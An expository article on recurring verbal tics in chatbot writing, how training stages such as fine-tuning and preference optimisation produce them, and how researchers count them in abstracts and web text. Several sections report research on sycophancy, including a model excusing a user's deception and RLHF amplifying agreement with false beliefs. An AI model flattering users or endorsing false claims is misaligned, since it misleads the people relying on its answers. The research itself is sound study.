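# Verbal tics in chatbot prose, and whether fluent text shows understanding

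## What a verbal tic is and how a chatbot learns to write

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Many readers now recognise habits in chatbot prose, such as stock praise ("You're absolutely right!"), favourite words ("delve") and contrasts of the form "It's not X, it's Y". The prose is also grammatical, orderly and easy to read, which many readers take as a sign that the system understands its subject. In both cases, readers use the style of a text to judge what produced it. How reliable those judgements are depends largely on how chatbots learn to write.

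Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their basil is drooping although they water it every day, and asks whether it needs a bigger pot. An invented but typical reply:

> Great question! Let's delve into what's going on here. The problem probably isn't too little water, it's cramped roots: if you can see them poking out of the drainage holes, move the plant to a pot one size up. Remember, repotting isn't a chore, it's a fresh start, and your attention to detail is a testament to how much you care. Would you like me to draw up a watering schedule?

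All the advice is in the third sentence. The rest of the reply includes praise for an ordinary question, "delve" where "look" would do, "a testament to", and a closing offer of something nobody asked for. "Repotting isn't a chore, it's a fresh start" rejects a view that the user never expressed. The third sentence has the same construction, but it gives the user useful information by ruling out thirst, which they might well have suspected since they had been pouring on water.

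*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". The first of the definition's two conditions is recurrence, which requires repeated observations across comparable contexts or within one long conversation. The basil reply by itself therefore contains only candidate tics. A single "delve" is a word choice until it also turns up in the replies about mortgages and Roman history.

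The second condition is that the expression is only weakly tied to need. Raw frequency is a poor measure of this because some expressions are frequent because they are needed. A guide to home wiring has to use the term "circuit breaker" on every page, and reassurance may be right for someone who has just disclosed a bereavement, even if the chatbot reassures everyone who does so. A better measure compares the chatbot's rate with a human baseline, the rate at which people use the expression in writing of the same kind and purpose, so an encyclopedia article is a poor baseline for a support conversation.

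Even a good baseline can't show whether a particular use is needed, because the same form can be useful in one place and unnecessary in another, as in the basil reply. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) study this problem for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They first exclude uses that are plainly wrong, then check whether the context raised X as a possibility and whether rejecting X adds information. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has reported that a faster processor did not help. The contrast is unneeded if nothing has suggested that the processor is the problem, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Of 307 uses by five commercial models, slightly more than half were classed as correct but unneeded, and only four as defective. A language model assigned those labels and an audit followed, so the exact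 split should be treated with some caution. Human writers also produced unneeded contrasts, in a third of a small sample of 33. A filter that deleted every "not X, but Y" would therefore remove some useful sentences.

### Tics and sycophancy

Complaints about chatbot prose often fail to distinguish tics from sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. "Great question!" can be both. It is a tic if the chatbot opens every answer with it, and it is mildly sycophantic if the question was ordinary. Wu and colleagues point out that the two require different evidence. A phrase count measures only wording, so detecting sycophancy requires someone to check whether the situation warranted what the reply endorsed.

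Verbal tics and errors can each occur without the other. An arithmetic tutor might begin every reply with "Let's delve into this!" and end every reply by offering another exercise. If a pupil writes that 18 − 12 is 5, the tutor can still correct the answer to 6 between those two stock phrases.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an account of a study of eleven language models, gives an example of the opposite kind. A user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed asked whether this was wrong. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" how the relationship worked apart from money. This excuses two years of deception without using "You're absolutely right!" or anything else found on a list of chatbot clichés. According to Stanford, the models rarely wrote that a user was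 "right" and tended to use neutral, academic wording. Participants in a later part of the study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective equally often, so the wording seems to have hidden the sycophancy from them too.

Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that praise and false agreement are separate behaviours. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, took simple sums and facts that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added a user who asserted a right or a wrong answer. They recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and, for each behaviour, subtracted the average for replies without it from the average for replies with it. The difference is a direction that they could add to the activations while the model was running. Adding the direction for praise produced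 more praise and left the rate of false agreement almost unchanged. The direction for false agreement likewise increased that behaviour with little effect on praise. Most of this work used short, artificial exchanges, although the separation also appeared on two harder tests. If it holds generally, a developer who trains a model not to flatter users should not expect it to stop agreeing with their false claims.

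### From raw text to a chatbot

The making of a chatbot starts with a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe how developers strip out menus and boilerplate, remove duplicate documents, filter for toxicity and give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books. A program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's parameters so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

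L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the token that actually came next, and P is the probability the model gave it based on the k tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum. If it gave it one in a hundred, the token adds about −4.6. Over trillions of tokens, a model does well by matching the probabilities in the text, including those of its mannerisms. This is the first stage at which a habit of wording can enter. If a certain kind of essay tends to describe buildings as "a testament to" something, a model that predicts such essays well will do the same. A collection weighted towards formal prose also makes formal words more likely. Removing duplicate documents does not remove a phrase that a million different documents share.

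The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, the rights of plant breeders and a note on the calendar for 2009. Given the basil question, such a model might well treat it as a post on a gardening forum and add three more questions.

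In practice, the line between a base model and later training is less clear than the definition suggests. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, including the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately put examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning into midtraining, the second of the three stages of base training. A habit that already appears in such a base model may have come from assistant-style text, so its presence there is weaker evidence about ordinary human writing than it seems.

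The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same objective but changes the text. The model now trains on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to imitate the answers. In doing so, it picks up the format of a reply and learns to follow instructions. A company can also use this stage to give the model a deliberate tone of voice, such as the formal sympathy of a customer-service bot.

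A model tends to copy the habits of its example answers, which another language model has often written. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents English and Czech texts that many models generated for comparison with standard collections of human writing. In the English texts, "testament to" was rare or absent in base models and common in models with instruction training, including models from different companies. The researchers suggest that developers train on one another's output, so phrases like this pass from model to model. That is plausible, though the same pattern would appear if each company had arrived at the phrase separately.

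Narrow examples also cause mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few favoured answers out of many acceptable ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 trained through the same stages on different data. After SFT, the version trained on the reasoning of just two teacher models had 62% less variety of meaning than the base model, averaged over fifteen tasks. The version trained on more varied sources had 38% less. The loss was mainly in content, while variety of vocabulary held steady or rose, so mode collapse in this sense is related to verbal tics but distinct from them.

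**Preference training.** After SFT, most chatbots are trained on judgements of which of two answers is better, made either by people or by a language model, called an LLM judge. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model to score answers. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

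Neither method needs a record of why an answer won. Suppose raters compare two replies about the basil that give identical advice, and 55 times in 100 they pick the one that opens with praise. Although nobody decided that chatbots should compliment people on their questions, the reward model will learn to score the compliment slightly higher, and training will keep pushing the chatbot towards compliments for as long as it runs. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that the linguist Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, suspect that chatbots' favourite words have a similar origin, with raters slightly preferring certain words and training amplifying those preferences. An LLM used as a judge also has biases that training can pass on.

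Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of language style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Peng and colleagues looked for its effect on the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in five families of open models. The construction became more frequent from the base model to SFT in all five, and more frequent again after preference training with DPO in the two families that had released a DPO version. In the public preference data for those two, the chosen answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones. This evidence is correlational, since no models were retrained under controlled conditions, and most of these small models still used the construction less than the human writers did. Preference training can also discourage a habit. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, adjusted their preference data to favour concise answers.

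Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the code runs or the sum is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, reports that preference training is often dropped altogether for reasoning and agent work. A checker that looks only at the final number neither rewards nor penalizes "delve", so a habit picked up earlier could survive. But Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also covered general chat, where an LLM judge supplied the reward, so stylistic preferences again influenced training.

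*What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A reward can make a phrase more frequent only after the model has produced it, so a tic's first few instances must come from an earlier stage. The same is true of RLHF, which scores the model's own answers. DPO is less restricted because the chosen answers may come from another model and contain that model's phrases.

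A finished model generates text by sampling one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and another called top-p discards the least likely ones. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a model gives two possible openings probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to roughly 80% and 20%, so a mild preference learned in training can look like a fixed habit in use.

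Each drawn token also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which a model starts to repeat a passage and its own output reinforces the repetition, sometimes for hundreds of tokens. The usual remedies lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, or block repeated sequences outright. They help within a single conversation, but they don't affect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand conversations. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot by themselves restore the variety that training has removed.

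All of these stages affect fluency. A text is fluent if it is grammatical, well organised and easy to read, whether or not it is true. Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to each other, though exactly what that requires is disputed. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people used to infer the quality of the content too quickly from the quality of the form, and that ChatGPT broke that link.

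## Which habits recur and how they are counted

In July 2025 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, filed a complaint on GitHub. pr337h4m's *Bug Report* quotes the central charge, that Claude wrote "You're absolutely right!" (or "correct") "on a sizeable fraction of responses". *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything* retells the complaint's example, in which the user had typed only "Yes please." The user wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, change its standing instructions, or remove the phrases. The complaint called the habit sycophancy, and often it may have been, but "Yes please" contains no claim to be right about, so in this example the phrase is only a tic.

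### The main habits

Stock praise usually comes at the start of a reply and offers of further help at the end ("Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?"). Wu and colleagues group repeated openings, summaries and invitations to continue into one category, stock framing.

Announced candour is the habit of labelling a statement as frank before making it, as in "honest caveat" or "I'll be straight with you". Calling a caveat honest adds no information. The label can prepare someone for bad news, but it serves no purpose before a routine remark, such as one about oven temperatures.

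The words a model overuses are mostly style words, which can appear in a text on any subject. "Delve" is the best known, and others include "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcase". Juzek and Ward identified 21 such words in scientific abstracts. Phrases recur too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) examines a memoir of about 31,000 words that ChatGPT wrote in 2022. The memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. In a passage of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the most common three-word phrase is "he could not", which appears 22 times.

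The em dash, the long dash that marks a break or an aside, is the best-known habit of punctuation.

Corrective contrasts come in several forms, including "not only X but Y" and a version split over two sentences. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", and traces the figure to classical rhetoric, where it is called epanorthosis. Cicero told the Senate that the conspirator Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself by adding that Catiline was even coming into the Senate. His correction adds a worse fact, whereas the line about the course only makes the course sound grander.

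### Four ways to count

Suppose a developer collects 100 replies averaging 200 words, and 60 of them open with "Great question!" The rate per thousand words is the number of occurrences divided by the total number of words, times 1,000. Here that is 60 ÷ 20,000 × 1,000, or 3.

The share of responses, which Wu and colleagues call response incidence, ignores length:

I = (responses that contain the pattern) ÷ (all responses)

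Here the incidence is 60%. If the next version of the chatbot writes replies three times as long with the same openings, the rate falls from 3 to 1 while the incidence stays at 60%. The rate alone would suggest that the developer had removed most of the compliments, though users would still see as many as before. For habits that can occur anywhere in a reply, greater length raises the incidence even if the rate stays the same. With one em dash per thousand words, scattered at random, about 18% of 200-word replies contain a dash, compared with about 45% of 600-word replies. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report length alongside either measure.

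Researchers also have to decide what counts as an occurrence. A search for "You're absolutely right" misses "You are absolutely right" unless the search pattern covers both. A coding assistant may show its intermediate reasoning and progress messages, and a stock opener in those is weak evidence about the final answers.

The third measure is a ratio to a human baseline. In Massaro's larger comparison, models produced "one of the most" 2,787 times in 8 million tokens, and people produced it 870 times in a collection of the same size, a ratio of 3.2. A simple ratio breaks down when the human count is zero. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* handles this with a log prevalence ratio, as *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) defines it:

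LPR(w) = log(ℓ_M(w) ÷ ℓ_H(w)), where ℓ(w) = (c(w) + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

N is the number of passages, and c(w) is the number in which the word w appears within a window of 12 tokens. The subscripts M and H stand for model and human. If a word appears in 40 of 100,000 model passages and in no human ones, adding half to each count makes the ratio 40.5 ÷ 0.5, or 81. The score is the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 4.4. It is zero for a word that models and people use equally often, and negative for one that models use less. Each passage counts at most once for a given word, so a passage that repeats the word ten times can't distort the result.

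None of these three measures shows whether an expression was needed. For that, Wu and colleagues propose contextually unwarranted incidence:

U = (responses with at least one unneeded use of the pattern) ÷ (all responses)

If annotators judge 50 of the 60 compliments unneeded, U is 50%. The Mandarin study in the previous section used a different denominator, dividing unneeded contrasts by all contrasts. For "Great question!", that method would give 83%.

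U is also the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on judgement. Two annotators who labelled possible corrective contrasts in Italian texts for Boggia reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This may be partly why nearly all the large published counts use the other three measures.

### Counts from published text

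Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Because they had no list of which abstracts were written or edited with a model, they borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years.

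For each word, p is the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it. The expected share, q, comes from drawing a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 and extending it to 2024. The line leaves out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's abstracts. The excess can be measured as a ratio, p ÷ q, or a gap, p − q. "Delves" had a ratio of 28. "Potential" was far too common to have a ratio like that, but its gap was 5.2 percentage points. Both measures are useful because a rise from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts is large as a ratio and small as a gap, and a rise from 50% to 60% is the reverse.

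By these measures, 454 words were in excess in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the Covid pandemic. The pandemic words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new disease explains a sudden rise in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of a research topic that would make biologists use "showcasing" more often.

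The gap also gives a minimum for how many abstracts were processed by a model. If 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" but would not have otherwise, a model probably processed at least that many. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained any word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that a language model had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

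Two of the same researchers later showed how far below the truth such a minimum can be. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the papers containing a word are a mixture. Let f be the observed share of papers with the word, h the share there would be if people wrote everything, m the share among papers written with a model's help, and β the fraction of papers that had such help. Then:

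f = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (f − h) ÷ (m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (f − h) ÷ (1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points is itself a minimum for β, but 17 ÷ 67 gives a higher one, 25%, because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and a model's use of it there adds nothing to the gap. If the list of words is long enough, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true β. This method raises the estimate for 2024 abstracts to 31%. For full papers in December 2025 the estimate is 89%, which includes papers where a model may have helped with only one paragraph.

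The 89% figure depends on extending the pre-ChatGPT trend for three years, during which people may have picked up the marker words or begun to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated documents and recovered the right answer to within two percentage points, but a simulation can't show whether human vocabulary kept following the earlier trend. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a critique whose title includes the objection that lexical change "is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence". But over 70% of the researchers in one publisher's mid-2025 survey reported using a model to help them write, so a high figure is at least plausible.

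In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published for the Pew Research Center in August, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They counted markers of AI writing on the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, uses of 27 typical AI words and phrases rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36.

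Pew describes the last of these as a near-tripling, which is correct but depends on an unusually low starting point. The first sample could include only pages a few months old, so it may not have been typical. The contrasts had already reached 1.88 in the second half of 2023 and rose only about a quarter from there. Even in 2026, there was only about one such contrast per 4,200 words. Em dash use, however, did not clearly rise until 2025.

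Text on the web comes from people and from old and new models, so these figures don't show how any current model writes. *The Economist* tested current models in July 2026. According to extracts in a blog post by Gruber (2026), its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of *Economist* articles and asked them to write the full articles without web access. The journalists compared 1.2 million words of human and AI text. They also checked the AI texts against American journalism and popular novels, in case the differences only reflected the magazine's style.

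Claude was the only model that used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer. The models also used fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. Their most overused word was "and". *The Economist* attributes some of the missing punctuation to the lack of quotations from experts. This may be a result of the set-up, since a model working from a summary can't interview anyone.

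### Corrective contrasts by genre

Boggia's study shows how to calculate a ratio to a human baseline, and how little a small sample can support. Boggia counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y" in seven genres. The human texts included speeches by Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, Mill's *On Liberty*, and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Three sizes of Claude wrote the model texts, from prompts that did not mention correction. For each genre g, the Epanorthosis Index divides the model's density of contrasts by the human density:

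EI_g = D_g ÷ H_g

An index of 1 means the model uses the figure as often as people do in that genre. The densities below are per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Human | Claude | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
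| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

In oratory the index is 33.5 ÷ 14.9, or about 2.2, so the models used more than twice as many contrasts as the human speakers. In informal answers it is 1.3 ÷ 8.2, or about 0.2. The plain average of the seven indices is 1.2, which is close to the human level of 1 only because the excess in some genres cancels the shortfall in others. To avoid this, Boggia proposes averaging the logarithms of the indices, ignoring their signs. With the rounded figures in the table, this average is about 0.63, which means the models were typically off by a factor of 1.9 in one direction or the other. Some of that is noise, because when the true index is 1, a chance error in either direction raises the average.

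The p column comes from a permutation test. Boggia cut the texts into windows of a few hundred words, shuffled the labels "human" and "model" among them 5,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a gap as large as the real one. For oratory this happened 3% of the time. But Boggia ran seven such tests, and if models and people did not differ in any genre and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.05 or below would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by seven, which lowers it to about 0.007. The p-values for oratory and informal answers are both well above that, and Boggia calls both results suggestive.

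The samples are also small. The oratory figures come from 17 windows of model text and 19 of human text. If a window is about 300 words long, the model text contains roughly 17 contrasts and the human text 8 or 9. In informal answers, the model's 21 windows would contain about one contrast in total, and two or three more would have changed the result considerably. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the figures don't show how Claude compares with a modern speechwriter.

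The detector may also produce more false positives in human text than in model text. Boggia checked an Italian version against hand labels and found that 82% of the passages it flagged in model text were real corrective contrasts, compared with only 17% in human text, because people often use the same words for ordinary qualifications. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for the English version. If they were the same, and the detector missed real contrasts equally often in both kinds of text, the corrected index would be around 11 for oratory. For informal answers it would rise to about 0.8, nearly eliminating the shortfall. I would not rely on either number, but they show how much the index depends on the detector's accuracy.

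### How the habits change between models

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares nine models with human writers on the same topics, using 10,000 human articles and 90,000 AI-generated ones. Graphite, the digital marketing agency that ran the study, has made its articles and counts available for others to check. Without matched topics, a word like "landscape" could look like a model's habit just because more of its articles were about gardens. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), Graphite counts an expression as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers and it passes a minimum frequency. Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models.

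GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers and well-known tells such as "delve" 29% less often. But it used expressions for what things are not, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often. A reader who checked only for "delve" and dashes would have found Astra's articles less suspicious than the human ones. The figure of 12 can't be compared with Boggia's 2.2 for oratory, because Graphite's category is wider and its texts are web articles.

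Other companies' models had different habits. Claude Opus 5 made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. About two-thirds of the tells belonged to only one model family. Habits also changed within a family. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shared only 45% of the tells that Graphite found in the two models. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

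Graphite later added Claude Opus 5.5 to its counts. According to Franzen, it used 0.015 em dashes per thousand words, down from 2.92 in Opus 5. "Is genuinely", the counted phrase closest to announcing honesty, was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5. But "can help you" became eight times as common, and the total number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548. Druck guesses that developers train against the well-known tells, though Graphite's counts can't show whether they do.

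These figures describe articles written in response to one fixed prompt, so they don't measure conversational habits such as "You're absolutely right!" When researchers search thousands of phrases for the most extreme ones, some will look extreme partly by luck, and their ratios will shrink in a new sample. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another.

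The choice of human baseline also makes a large difference. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per thousand words, which was close to the rate of Graphite's human writers but more than twice the 1.1 that Pew found on web pages in early 2026. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, found about one em dash per thousand words in leading newsletters before ChatGPT and nearly five in 2026. The same Opus 5 article could therefore seem to have many em dashes or few, depending on what a reader usually reads.

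### Why no marker identifies the author of one text

"Delves" is among the strongest markers. It appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected from the earlier trend, so roughly 27 in every 28 of the abstracts that contained it would not have done so on that trend. Even so, Kobak and colleagues warn that their method cannot identify individual abstracts that a chatbot wrote or edited. A scientist whose abstract contains the word may have had a chatbot write it, had one correct the English, or picked up the word from other people's abstracts. The absence of "delves" is even weaker evidence, since most abstracts that a chatbot has edited don't contain it.

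A marker's value also depends on how common AI text is where the reader finds it. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI-written pages and 5% of human ones, a ratio of 12. Pew's detector, which looks for many statistical patterns at once, found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages and one in a hundred .edu pages. If those shares are right, 1,000 .com pages would include 60 AI pages with the phrase and 45 human ones, so a reader who attributed them all to AI would be right a little more than half the time. Among 1,000 .edu pages, there would be 6 AI pages with the phrase and about 50 human ones, so the same reader would be wrong nearly nine times in ten.

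Better detectors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Pew's detector also flagged about 0.5% of the .edu pages collected in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and people presumably wrote nearly all of those pages. If the error rate has stayed the same, about half of the .edu pages it flagged in 2026 were false alarms, although it flagged so few (around 16) that the true proportion could be quite different.

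Human writers also vary a great deal. Boggia suggests that three or more corrective contrasts in a short passage are a strong sign of AI text, but never a conclusive one. Boggia counts 17.2 contrasts per 10,000 words in Mill's *On Liberty* and 1.4 in Claude's encyclopedia articles, so a search for contrasts alone would be more likely to flag Mill than Claude.

People also change how they write once a marker becomes well known. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), Bestvater mentions people who say they now avoid em dashes, while the psychologist Roger Kreuz sees people using more of the chatbots' rare words in speech. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. Opus 5.5 hardly uses em dashes, so if the only possible authors were that model and a person, an em dash would be good evidence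 for the person.

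## The view that raters and reward models create the habits

A common explanation is that preference training turns raters' slight preferences for certain words, compliments or layouts into conspicuous habits. This could happen even if many users dislike the result, because each rater compares only a few answers, and a compliment that seems pleasant in one comparison may become tiresome only when someone reads it every day.

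### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

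Rearranging gives r_A − r_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability that A wins. If raters choose an answer with a certain phrase over an otherwise identical one 55% of the time, the phrase adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward.

Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the distance from the starting model. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the new probabilities depart from the old ones.) The exact solution is:

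π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is its probability after training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the rewards have more effect. DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain the phrase. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so about 7% of answers contain it after training. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, and the phrase ends up in about 36% of answers. Two rounds at 0.1, the second starting from the result of the first, would have the same effect as one round at 0.05 if the raters' preference stayed the same. The table repeats the calculation for other win rates, also starting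 from 1%.

| Win rate | Reward advantage | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 2% | 5% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7% | 36% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 37% | 97% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that answers with the phrase are otherwise as good as those without it, that the advantage is the same for every question, that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these is likely to be strictly true. A reward model may fail to learn a 55% preference or may exaggerate it, and a developer may stop training early.

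Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that does not need the first two assumptions. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share of answers to a given question is:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, m₁ is the average of exp(r ÷ β) over those answers, and m₀ is the same average over the answers that lack it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model never produces the feature, p is zero and the share stays at zero.

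The averages also depend heavily on the highest rewards, so a phrase can spread even if raters do not like it. If nine in ten answers with the phrase score −0.2, the tenth scores 1, and every answer without it scores 0, then answers with the phrase score slightly worse on average. But with β at 0.1, m₁ is about 2,200 and m₀ is 1, which takes the phrase from 1% of answers to 96%. It spreads because it happens to occur in the best answers. The example is artificial, since some answers without the phrase would be excellent too, but it shows that a tic can be a by-product of something raters had good reason to reward. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with a user's false belief often received higher rewards, and that the size and sign of the difference in reward predicted which way the models' behaviour would drift.

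### Two studies of favoured words

Mathematically, a slight preference would be enough. Juzek and Ward have tried twice to find out whether raters actually prefer words like "delve".

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and stopped when they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen the most in published abstracts, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

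Juzek and Ward found no evidence that training data or model architecture caused the overuse. The 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This is evidence against ChatGPT simply copying its training data, although outsiders don't know what text ChatGPT-3.5 was trained on. To test architecture, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share an architecture, by measuring per-word entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text was to each model. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones to the base model (1.633 against 1.616), but much more predictable to the chat model (0.886 against 1.051). The shared architecture can't explain that difference. However, the chat model had gone through SFT as well as RLHF, and the measure covers whole abstracts, so the comparison can't isolate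 the effect of RLHF or the 21 words. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data and architecture have some influence.

They also tested raters directly. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none, and 201 people in India chose between them. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result depended on "delve". When it appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the favoured words about 52% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. By 2024 some participants may have known "delve" as a sign of AI writing. The method also put the favoured words at a disadvantage, because forcing in a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't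 fit makes an abstract worse.

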